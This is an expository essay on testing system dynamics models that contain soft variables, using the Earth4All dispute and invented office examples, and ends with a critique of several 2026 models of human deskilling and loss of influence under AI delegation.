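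In a 2024 memo to the Club of Rome, *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)*, Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and colleagues urged the Club to withdraw the Earth4All model. They argued that its builders had fixed most outcomes in advance with functions that move a variable from a set value in 1980 to a set value in 2100. They found that disposable income dominates the wellbeing index. They also pointed out that two curves, for the effects of inequality and public spending, determine social trust, and asked where the curves came from.

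In *Response to review of Earth4All model*, Randers (2024) said that most of the exponential functions represent decay processes inside the model rather than control from outside it. He described the model as a rough aid to clear thinking and invited his critics to build a better one that would overturn the book's conclusions. None of his nine numbered replies explains the two trust curves, and a reviewer should be able to ask for a curve's source without having to build another world model.

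The memo's claim that the model has no stock of trust goes too far. The diagram of the trust module includes an "indicated" level of trust and a time for establishing it, which suggests a smoothing function. Such a function contains a hidden stock, and its equation is the one the agency's model uses for trust, with a single time constant. The fair criticism is that trust then rises and falls at the same speed, and that the model doesn't show separately what builds trust and what depletes it.

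Critics and defenders disagree partly about which tests are fair. Ragnarsdóttir and colleagues ran the model to 2200 and found that the population of one age group fell to several hundred million below zero. Randers called it meaningless to run a model so far beyond its purpose. He has a point about the forecast, but a negative population still reveals a fault in the equations, because people leave each age group after a fixed delay, however many are in it.

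The memo also reports that after 2040, well within the model's horizon, the model has more workers than people of working age. Randers doesn't address this. Later retirement could explain part of the excess, because the memo counts people as working-age only up to 60, while the model's labour market refers to a pension age.

Randers also disclosed that the book was essentially complete before the team generated the model's scenarios, and thought this should reassure the critics. It does mean that faults in the model don't refute the book, but also that the scenarios aren't evidence for the book's recommendations. Earth4All says on its website that nobody needs a model to defend its main conclusion, and that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the components of wellbeing.

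### Checks for a reviewer

These disputes suggest seven checks for any model with soft variables. A reviewer needs the equations and a working copy of the model.

1. **Trace each soft variable forward.** If it affects nothing else, as with quality of life in World2, the reviewer can judge it as an index. If it drives other variables, the reviewer should ask for evidence of that effect.
2. **Mark the observed range on every curve.** At the agency, reviewers have only worked at a load of 1, so the rest of the curve for hurried checking is judgment, however well the model fits past results.
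3. **Compare like with like.** A partial relationship needs cases in which the other inputs were similar. The output of the full model needs data in which everything moved.
4. **Look for outcomes set from outside.** The reviewer changes something that ought to affect the soft variable and sees whether it responds. Earth4All's diagram includes a switch that apparently lets users set the time for introducing a policy directly. If so, the reviewer should run the model both ways, because with the switch on, tension and trust no longer affect that time.
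5. **Check the accounts.** No stock of people should go below zero, and no more people should have jobs than are available to work. The reviewer should check this in every scenario, not only the standard run.
6. **Ask for data that the modellers didn't use.** If they used the whole historical record to adjust the model, they can publish predictions for the next few years and wait.
7. **Ask what result would have changed the conclusion.** The modellers should be able to name one, preferably in a document that they wrote before running the model.

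## Testing the model and reporting no more than it supports

World3 would have matched seventy years of history with almost any pollution curve at high levels, so a good fit to past data is a poor first test of a model. *Model validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) puts that test last. The modeller should first check each equation without running the model, then run it under unusual conditions to expose faulty equations, and only then compare its output with history. If the model fails one of the earlier tests, the modeller has to change the equations, not adjust parameters until the output looks right. On this view, a critic can refute a model by showing that one of its equations conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the output matches the record.

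Modellers have often skipped validation. *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996) notes how little explicit effort the field had put into it.

### Six tests on one equation

Suppose an office that decides all its claims by hand buys an AI system and gives it 60 per cent of them. (The office and its figures are invented.) The modeller sets the staff's competence at deciding claims without AI to 1 on the day before, and assumes this rule:

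change in competence per year = ((1 − D)^k − competence) / T

D is the delegation share, so 1 − D is the share of claims that staff still decide by hand. T is a time constant in years, and k sets how strongly competence depends on practice. When D is 0.6, competence approaches 0.4 if k is 1 and 0.8 if k is 0.25.

The tests below follow Barlas's order, with extra steps for soft variables in the middle.

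1. **Units.** Competence, D and k have no unit and T is in years, so both sides of the equation are "per year". Barlas adds that an equation should pass without scaling constants that have no real meaning. Here k does have one. If k is 1, for example, staff who keep half their practice end up half as competent.
2. **Extreme conditions.** With no delegation, competence stays at 1, which is right. With complete delegation it falls to 0, as if staff would forget how to assess any claim at all. They would probably remember something, so the modeller should add a lower limit or avoid using the equation near complete delegation.
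3. **Removal.** The modeller holds competence at 1 and runs the model again. If the recommendation doesn't change, the decision doesn't depend on competence.
4. **Curve shape.** The modeller tries other values of k, and other curves if experts have drawn them.
5. **Structure.** The modeller replaces the rule with a different one that people who know the work would also defend. Perhaps staff need only a certain amount of practice, and 30 per cent of their old caseload is enough. Staff who keep 40 per cent then lose nothing.
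6. **Fit to data.** Where records exist, the modeller compares them with the output.

For the last test, Barlas recommends comparing patterns, such as trends and the timing of peaks, instead of individual points. Standard statistics can help if a system fluctuates around a steady state. A lasting loss of human influence would be a one-off change, like a boom and bust. No general statistical test exists for such changes, and the best option is to compare visible features like the height of a peak.

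Barlas also warns against testing whether the difference between model and data is statistically significant. The usual tests require independent data, but each simulated value depends on the one before. The customary 5 per cent threshold has nothing to do with the model's purpose. And a model passes when the test finds no difference, which is likely when there are few data. If the staff's true accuracy is 65 per cent, a model that predicts 75 per cent will pass a test on 40 claims about two times in three, but will almost always fail a test on 700.

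### From under two years to never

Suppose we can establish only that k is between 0.25 and 2 and that T is between 2 and 15 years. The table shows how long competence takes to fall to 0.5 after the office delegates 60 per cent of its claims.

| | T = 2 years | T = 5 years | T = 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | Never | Never | Never |
| k = 0.5 | Never | Never | Never |
| k = 1 | 3.6 years | 9.0 years | 26.9 years |
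| k = 2 | 1.8 years | 4.5 years | 13.6 years |

If k is below about 0.76, competence settles above 0.5 whatever T is.

Competence declines in every run because (1 − D)^k is below 1 whenever D and k are above zero. A modeller could truthfully report a decline in all of 10,000 simulations, but the equation guarantees that result. Under the other rule, where 30 per cent of the old caseload is enough practice, competence never declines. Varying k and T can't show that the result depends on the choice of rule, because no value of either turns one rule into the other.

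Varying one parameter at a time can miss even what the original equation implies. Suppose the office wants to know whether competence could halve within ten years, and the modeller starts from k = 0.5 and T = 12. Cutting T to 2 makes competence decline faster, but the decline still stops at 0.63. Raising k to 2 brings competence down to 0.5, but only after 10.9 years. Both tests suggest that competence won't halve within ten years, but changing both parameters together brings it to 0.5 in 1.8 years.

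This gets worse as the number of parameters grows. If the ranges of three parameters form the sides of a cube, tests that start at the centre and move one parameter at a time stay within the largest ball that fits inside, which takes up 52 per cent of the cube's volume. With ten parameters, the equivalent ball takes up only 0.25 per cent.

### Service standards at a British bank

Sometimes a modeller can estimate soft variables from records instead of guessing ranges. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) sought to explain why service quality kept falling. The American Customer Satisfaction Index for services was 69.4 per cent in 2000, 5 percentage points lower than in 1994. Oliva and Sterman suspected that services are especially prone to falling quality because they depend on labour, customers can't easily inspect what they are buying, and staff produce the service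 as they deliver it.

Oliva and Sterman built a simulation of a lending centre at a large British bank, and calibrated it with statistical estimation, archived records, interviews and observation. Two of its soft variables are useful for a model of oversight. Work pressure is the capacity needed for the waiting orders divided by the capacity available, much like load at the benefits agency, so a modeller can calculate it from records of orders and staff. The service standard is the time that staff think an order deserves. Nobody records that, so they inferred it from how the time spent per order changed.

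They found that the standard fell along with actual practice when staff hurried, but didn't recover when the pressure eased. Temporary staff shortages could therefore lower quality permanently.

The same process could operate among the agency's reviewers. Suppose their initial standard, the time they think a check deserves, is 6 minutes. In each busy quarter they spend a fifth less than their current standard, and by the end of the quarter the standard has moved halfway towards the time they actually spend. It doesn't change in quiet quarters. After four busy quarters, each followed by a quiet one, the standard is 3.9 minutes, though the agency's procedures may still specify 6.

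The study shows that modellers can use records to estimate a soft variable, and that data could contradict the estimate. It covers only one lending centre, so its estimates may not apply elsewhere. Inferring a standard from time per order also requires ruling out other reasons for faster work, such as simpler applications. Interviews and observation help with this. A modeller at the agency would have the same problem if the AI's files became easier to read.

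### Different parameters, same record

Even good records may not determine the parameters. A parameter is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single out its value. In the competence equation, k and T aren't separately identifiable from three years of results.

| Years after delegation | Competence if k = 0.5 and T = 4 | Competence if k = 2 and T = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
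| 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The two versions stay within 0.01 of each other for the first three years, although staff eventually lose about a third of their competence in one and most of it in the other. The early decline depends almost entirely on (1 − 0.4^k)/T, the total decline divided by the time constant, so a large, slow decline initially looks like a small, quick one. Curve-fitting software will still report a best value for each parameter, and the result will seem far more certain than it is unless the modeller also checks how well other pairs of values fit.

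Results from an office that delegates 90 per cent of its claims would distinguish the two versions sooner than more years of testing at this one. After three years, competence there should be 0.64 with the first pair of values and 0.76 with the second, if staff at both offices respond to practice in the same way. Barlas calls this kind of comparison modified-behaviour prediction and classes it as a test of structure.

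### Exploring many models at once

When data can't settle the parameters or the equations, a modeller can run all the plausible versions. Pruyt and Kwakkel (2012), in *A Bright Future for System Dynamics*, complain that system dynamics modellers accept that uncertainty is everywhere but rarely explore it. They use the population of the Netherlands, about 16.7 million in 2011, to distinguish three tests that people often confuse. A sensitivity analysis might change that figure by 10 per cent. An uncertainty analysis would cover the plausible range for fifty years ahead, which they put at 14 to 24 million. An extreme-value test would set the population to zero to see whether the model still makes sense.

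Exploratory modelling starts with a fast, simple model. The modeller runs it tens of thousands of times, varying the parameters, curves, equations and boundaries together. Software then searches the results for combinations of conditions that often lead to bad outcomes. Finally, the modeller tests policies across all the runs, looking for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them rather than one that is best in a single forecast. *Using System Dynamics for Grand Challenges* (Kwakkel and Pruyt, 2015) likewise treats rival formulations of a model as hypotheses to explore alongside its parameters.

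Experts can contribute rival assumptions without having to agree. In a workshop on the effects of an ageing society, Pruyt and Kwakkel's group asked experts to draw nine developments over time and one relationship between variables. The modellers added all the drawings to a prepared model, ran it during the break and discussed the results afterwards.

An exploratory study of the office would include both rules for competence. If managers then asked how to protect competence, the search might show that it halves only under the first rule, and only when k is above 0.76. They would then know to find out how much practice staff need before spending money on anything else.

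Wide ranges can mislead too, because someone has to choose them. Suppose the modeller uses only the first rule, draws k evenly between 0.25 and 2 and T evenly between 2 and 15 years, and counts how often competence halves within ten years.

| Range for k | Runs in which competence halves within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 2 | 32% |
| 0.25 to 1 | 5% |
| 1 to 2 | 52% |

Nobody has measured k, so all three ranges are invented and none of the percentages is a probability. A reader who sees "32 per cent of 10,000 runs" may easily mistake that figure for a probability.

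Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, found that the choice of ranges changed their conclusions about hundreds of holders of water rights in the Upper Colorado River Basin. They used four sets of scenarios. One varied conditions around recent history, one came from climate projections, one came from reconstructions of the distant past, and one spanned all the others. The sets gave different answers about which factors made users vulnerable and which users were most robust. Drawing each factor independently also assumes that the factors are unrelated, and some combinations may never occur.

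Methods for analysing such runs have developed faster than methods for designing them. Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018) write that the literature on exploratory modelling hasn't adequately discussed how to set up the experiments, a gap that Kwakkel and Pruyt had also pointed out.

Exploration is still worthwhile, but its best results are thresholds. The long-run outcome changes at k = 0.76, whatever range the modeller samples. That threshold does depend on the equation and on the 60 per cent figure.

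### Grading the numbers

Readers can't tell from a range alone how good a number is. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a fuller notation in 1990, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to *Towards a Synthesis*, assessment is an expert's judgment of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a systematic review of how people produced it. Reviewers usually score pedigree on several criteria, from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says that the notation distinguishes inexactness, unreliability and ignorance, while ordinary statistics covers only inexactness.

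The reviewers' detection rate at the benefits agency shows why this helps. The numeral is 70, the unit is per cent of planted errors caught at 6 minutes per check, and the spread is 61 to 79. The assessment is that 70 is probably too high, because senior staff who rechecked approved claims found a rate nearer 55, which is below the spread. The pedigree is fairly good because the figure comes from a direct test of the right people, though with artificial errors. For k, the spread is 0.25 to 2 and the pedigree is close to zero.

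Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) turned the scheme into grades that range from statistically valid estimates to informed guesses, with rules for carrying the grades through a calculation. A result that relies on a guess then keeps that label in the summary.

Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, extends the scrutiny from the numbers to the people who use them. An auditor asks who the model is for, which assumptions are unstated, whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty, and whether the model answers the right question. For instance, the supplier of the office's AI system would prefer a low k and the staff's union a high one, and either could run a flawless sensitivity analysis around its preferred value.

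### A reporting standard

A short version of these schemes is enough for most models with soft variables. The modeller gives every number that affects the conclusion one of four labels:

- **Measured:** somebody counted or tested it directly.
- **Estimated:** somebody inferred it by fitting a model to records, as Oliva and Sterman did.
- **Elicited:** people who know the system supplied it.
- **Assumed:** the modeller chose it.

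| Number | Value | Label | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 70% | Measured | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Average loss of competence in the office's first three years | 6 to 7 points a year | Estimated | The data don't show where the decline stops |
| Detection multiplier at a load of 1.67 | 0.72 | Elicited | Reviewers have never worked at that load |
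| k | 0.25 to 2 | Assumed | Practice may matter only below some minimum |

A calculated result should carry the weakest label among the inputs that could change it. For example, a projected date for competence to halve should be labelled "assumed" if it depends on an assumption about later years, even if someone carefully measured the staff's competence for the first three.

The report should give directions, orderings and break-even values before any dates, because they usually hold under more changes to the model. For the office, delegating 90 per cent of claims reduces competence more than delegating 60 per cent, under both rules and for every k and T in the ranges. The report should also express the first rule's break-even value for k, 0.76, as something people can observe and test. It means that competence at this office would eventually halve only if staff competence at a similar office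 that delegates half its claims settles below 0.59. The date should come last, as a range from under two years to never, and the report could omit it with little loss.

The modeller should state the conclusion and, next to it, the assumption that would reverse it if wrong. The office's report could read: "Staff will lose competence after we delegate 60 per cent of claims, unless the remaining 40 per cent gives them enough practice. We have assumed that it doesn't."

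## Checking published models of AI disempowerment

Several models published in 2026 put human skill or influence into equations short enough to check by hand. A reviewer can ask how each model defines its soft variables and where its numbers come from, then change the form of an equation and see which results still hold.

### Fifteen to twenty years

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a government that relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Visible crises draw money and analysts away from prevention. Officials gradually lose the expertise to question AGI's recommendations, so they delegate more. The main soft variable is capacity, an institution's ability to contest and change those recommendations. It follows this rule, where D is the delegation share:

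next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

With full delegation, unused capacity falls by 17 per cent a year. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, institutions no longer have the resources to rebuild. The reported time to reach that threshold is 15 to 20 years without mitigation and 25 to 35 years with it.

Sahoo doesn't give a value for the threshold, and the result depends heavily on it. The figures below assume the full 17 per cent loss from the first year.

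| Threshold, as a share of starting capacity | Years to reach it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 9 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 2% | 21 |

Sahoo also doesn't specify how fast delegation grows as capacity falls, so nobody can recalculate the figure of 15 to 20 years from the published equations. The mitigations, such as a register where people can challenge AGI's decisions, don't appear in the equations. The delay attributed to them varies within the paper. The main text implies 10 to 15 years, a chart shows about 7, and the sensitivity analysis gives 5 to 10.

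The time to the threshold ranges from 8 to 50 years, depending on the assumed rate of loss. Sahoo concludes that the threshold isn't an artefact of particular parameters. That is true, but it follows from the equation, which has terms that reduce capacity and none that raise it, so any lasting delegation eventually takes capacity below any threshold. The paper's most ambitious reforms are supposed to let capacity recover, which can't happen under this equation.

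If training instead closes 1 per cent of the gap between current and original capacity each year, capacity settles at 5.6 per cent of its original level even with full delegation, so it never falls to a threshold of 5 per cent. If training closes 5 per cent of the gap each year, capacity settles at 23 per cent. Sahoo would reply that governments won't pay for this training while crises compete for the money. That may be right, but it needs separate evidence about budgets.

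### The evidence behind Sahoo's numbers

The 8 and 9 per cent figures come from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting. For the 9 per cent, Sahoo cites skill losses of 5 to 20 per cent a month and converts them to 8 to 12 per cent a year. But a loss of 10 per cent a month compounds to 72 per cent a year. One of the works cited for rapid loss is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a title that does not suggest rapid loss of professional skill.

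The two rates may also count the same loss twice, because delegation is a main reason capacity goes unused. At the 9 per cent rate alone, capacity would take 32 years to fall to 5 per cent of its original level, twice as long as in the table.

As a historical test, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The paper puts the fall at 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which implies a 2007 budget of about $174 billion, but the actual budget was over $2.5 trillion. Even with correct percentages, this would be a weak test, because spending is an input to capacity rather than a measure of it, and most of the period came before governments could delegate much to AI.

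Sahoo also reports a "68% welfare divergence" by 2050 if AGI keeps following the values of 2026, compared with 25 per cent if public forums can revise them. The 68 per cent appears only in a chart caption. Neither equation includes values or welfare, and Sahoo doesn't explain what the 68 per cent is a percentage of, so it shouldn't influence anyone's estimate.

The paper is more useful as a hypothesis about how crises wear down expertise. Sahoo suggests comparing how long policy experts stay in prevention jobs with how long they stay in agencies that respond to crises. Governments could make this comparison using personnel records. If prevention staff stayed just as long after a run of crises, the hypothesis would look weaker.

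### Learning that stops at zero

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track human capability, H, and delegation, D, each from 0 to 1. Capability changes at this rate:

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part represents learning and the second represents forgetting. In the baseline, α is 0.05, β is 0.03 and ε, a small ability to relearn from nothing, is 0.01. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and because other people delegate. As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes: people have full capability and delegate nothing, or they have no capability and delegate everything. The name comes from ecology, where enriching a food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

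The total loss comes from the learning term, which multiplies current capability by the share of work that people still do. At full delegation that share is zero, so people learn nothing. A larger relearning constant doesn't change this, because the equation multiplies it by that share.

People can also learn from teachers, manuals and old case files while AI does all the work. To represent this, a modeller can add an inflow τ(1 − H) that doesn't depend on delegation. At full delegation, capability then settles at τ/(τ + β), which is 0.25 with an invented τ of 0.01 and 0.5 with an invented τ of 0.03. In these examples, the high- and low-capability outcomes are both still stable if K is between 0.5 and 1, so people can still get stuck at low capability, but they no longer lose it completely.

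Two other models support this. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), unused skill drifts towards a default level, which can be above zero. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models education as a separate inflow.

| Model | Skill left after permanent full delegation |
|---|---|
| Sahoo | None |
| Park and colleagues | None |
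| The same model with teaching added | 0.25 if τ is 0.01 |
| Huang and Vishnoi | The default level, which they set to zero in their main analysis |
| Wu and colleagues | Above zero if there is any education |

A modeller who claims that people would lose a skill completely should therefore explain why teaching would stop too. Teaching might stop if nobody saw a reason to learn, but then the model should include the decision not to learn.

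### Would recovery take centuries?

A society that loses a skill may still be able to regain it. Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to regain the skills it lost.

Their baseline equation doesn't give that result. If each time step is a month, ten years of full delegation reduce capability from 1 to 0.03, and capability recovers to 0.5 a little over five years after people stop using AI. If each step is a year, ten years of full delegation reduce capability only to 0.74.

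Under the equation, capability takes about 92 steps to rise from zero to 0.5. Park and colleagues give 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another. The larger figure is 1/(αε), the time full recovery would take if people kept learning at their initial, very slow rate, but in the model learning speeds up as capability returns. With the invented teaching inflow of 0.01, capability would start from 0.25 instead of zero and reach 0.5 in 14 steps.

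### Why there are two outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi show that the two outcomes can arise only if the share of tasks people delegate changes, because with a fixed share, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. In their default setting, forgetting is twice as strong as learning, and someone who always delegates half of their tasks ends up with a skill of one-third.

When people delegate more because AI has been outperforming them, two outcomes are possible. Suppose a person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5. In the default setting, the person ends up fully skilled if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and fully dependent if they start with more. With better AI, more starting points lead to dependence. Huang and Vishnoi report that this pattern also appears in versions where people learn from the AI, though they haven't calibrated the model to real behaviour.

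The equation from Park and colleagues also has a single stable outcome when delegation is fixed below 100 per cent. This suggests that an organisation should set its delegation share by policy instead of raising it whenever the AI performs well for a month. Doing so removes the trap, but skill can still settle at a low level if the share is high.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of its model in which accumulated knowledge hinders fresh reasoning instead of helping it, and people's abilities can then rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The model allows AI to improve human thinking as well as weaken it, unlike the models by Sahoo and by Park and colleagues.

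### Thresholds on a curve

Wu and colleagues report a critical level of AI dependence at which a healthy state becomes unstable. But for any fixed level of dependence above zero, their equations are linear and have exactly one stable state, which moves smoothly as dependence rises. They located the threshold where that state changes fastest with dependence, which doesn't require the state to become unstable. They do say that the model is conceptual and that nobody has validated it quantitatively.

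Park and colleagues also put the threshold at the curve's steepest point, an AI capability of about 0.85, but their curve does drop sharply there. In simulations of 100 people, average capability falls from 0.59 to 0.16 as the AI's capability rises from 0.85 to 0.90.

That figure depends partly on where the simulation starts. Everyone in it begins with a capability near 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of their work. In a supplementary diagram, people instead start at 0.95 and delegate hardly any work, and they keep nearly all their capability until the AI's capability reaches 1. The published tests of the threshold vary five parameters but not the starting point. One of the five, the scope of tasks that AI can do, doesn't appear in the published equations, although the code is public.

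To find out which AI systems have passed the threshold, Park and colleagues divide each system's scores on four tests by expert scores, cap the results at 1 and take the average. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, but a lower published estimate of its bar exam result reduces that to 0.83, below the threshold. Today's best systems would probably reach the cap on all four tests, and at that level the model's only stable outcome is complete dependence. That result is a good reason to doubt that exam scores measure K. The model subtracts K and human capability from one another, so both must be on the same scale, and nobody has shown that exam scores are on that scale.

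Regular practice also appears to have increasing returns in the simulations. When the AI's capability is 0.9, final human capability is 0.16 without required practice, 0.22 if people do a tenth of their tasks unaided, 0.31 if they do a fifth and 0.53 if they do two-fifths. Park and colleagues say in their introduction that the one-fifth rule preserves most human capability, but 0.31 is less than a third. The increasing returns are still worth testing, because an organisation that tried only a little practice might wrongly conclude that practice doesn't work.

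### What the data fits show

Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates from four earlier studies, including the Polish colonoscopy study. They fitted each rate to a single decline over a single period, so the curve is certain to pass through the result, and they acknowledge that these fits have no degrees of freedom. For pilots, they treat a 38 per cent failure rate on some tasks as a 38 per cent loss of capability, although a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little.

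The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three shared parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounts for 98.1 per cent but takes 30 parameters. The model does better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

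That comparison may make the model look better than it is. Three shared parameters can't by themselves give Finland and Indonesia different scores in 2003, so the fit presumably takes each country's starting score from the data without counting it as a parameter. Much of the 94.6 per cent could then reflect lasting differences between countries. A fairer comparison would include a model in which every country keeps its first score.

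The fit also uses internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, because almost the whole period came before ChatGPT. It may be informative about phones and schools, but it can't test what happens when AI does people's work. Park and colleagues accept that the data don't establish a cause. They write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the two outcomes or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

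They do name two results that would support the model: a sudden drop in people's skill as AI improves, and a failure to regain that skill after they stop using AI. A long study could look for both, and a quick recovery would count against the model.

### A definition with a test, and a unit without one

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an adviser's influence as the probability that a person acts as the advice directs, rather than as they would have acted anyway. In its model, influence grows with use and fades with disuse. The paper calls this rule "deliberately a caricature", but people can measure influence as the paper defines it.

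The invented benefits agency could measure the AI's influence using old claims. It would randomly assign each claim a recommendation to approve or refuse, so that the two groups of claims are otherwise alike, and show both to reviewers. Suppose reviewers approve 90 per cent of claims when the AI recommends approval and 30 per cent when it recommends refusal. Under this definition, the AI's influence is the difference, 0.6. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan of their own, so the agency should also ask reviewers for their reasons.

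In contrast, *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses tokens, the pieces of words that language models process, to express how much text people can take in at once. The unit is impressive, but the quantity is mostly assumed. It falls from about 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026, which Eliav links to a loop of growing delegation and shrinking attention.

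The calculation multiplies a constant reading speed by the time people spend on a document and a factor for how much they reread. The entire decline comes from Eliav's figures for time, which fall from 25 minutes to 5, and for rereading, which fall from 2.0 to 1.2. Eliav describes both sets of figures as modelling assumptions or estimates.

The argument draws on measurements of how long office workers stayed on one screen, which was 150 seconds in 2004 and 47 seconds from 2016 to 2020. Gloria Mark, who collected the data, thinks attention had reached a plateau by then. If the 16,000 tokens had fallen in proportion to those screen times, they would have fallen to about 5,000, not 1,800. Eliav varied the two assumptions by 30 per cent and still found a decline, but that test can't show whether the assumptions themselves created the decline.

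### Adding resistance

The most general criticism is that some models include only feedback that makes matters worse. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this criticism of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues and of a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller AI harms add up to a collapse. Jedlička argues that both leave out conflict, organised resistance and differences between countries, so society moves towards disaster almost unopposed.

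His examples include English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. He expects skilled professionals to be better at organising than earlier workers who lost their jobs to machines. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form an opposing group. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The history is therefore better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. He also says he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a full procedure for building scenarios.

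The criticism applies only partly to the equations above. In the models by Park and colleagues and by Huang and Vishnoi, people delegate less when they do better than the AI. But the models leave out the kind of resistance Jedlička means, in which people delegate less because they worry about losing their skills or their say.

Even a very simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that AI makes some number of a country's decisions, and that the number would grow by 20 per cent a year without opposition. Opposition takes back half of those decisions each year if every harm leads to public concern, all the concern becomes political pressure, and all the pressure becomes law. In practice, some of the effect is lost at each of the three steps. (All the figures are invented.)

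| Share that gets through each step | Decisions taken back each year | Change in AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | Up 3% a year |
| 80% | 26% | Down 6% a year |

A model that leaves out resistance gives growth of 20 per cent a year in both cases. Including resistance makes the direction of change depend on whether each step passes on more or less than about 74 per cent. The shares passed on at each step are soft variables too, but past scandals offer some evidence about them. A researcher could count how many failures of government software reached the news, how many of those led to a parliamentary inquiry, and how many inquiries led to a new rule.
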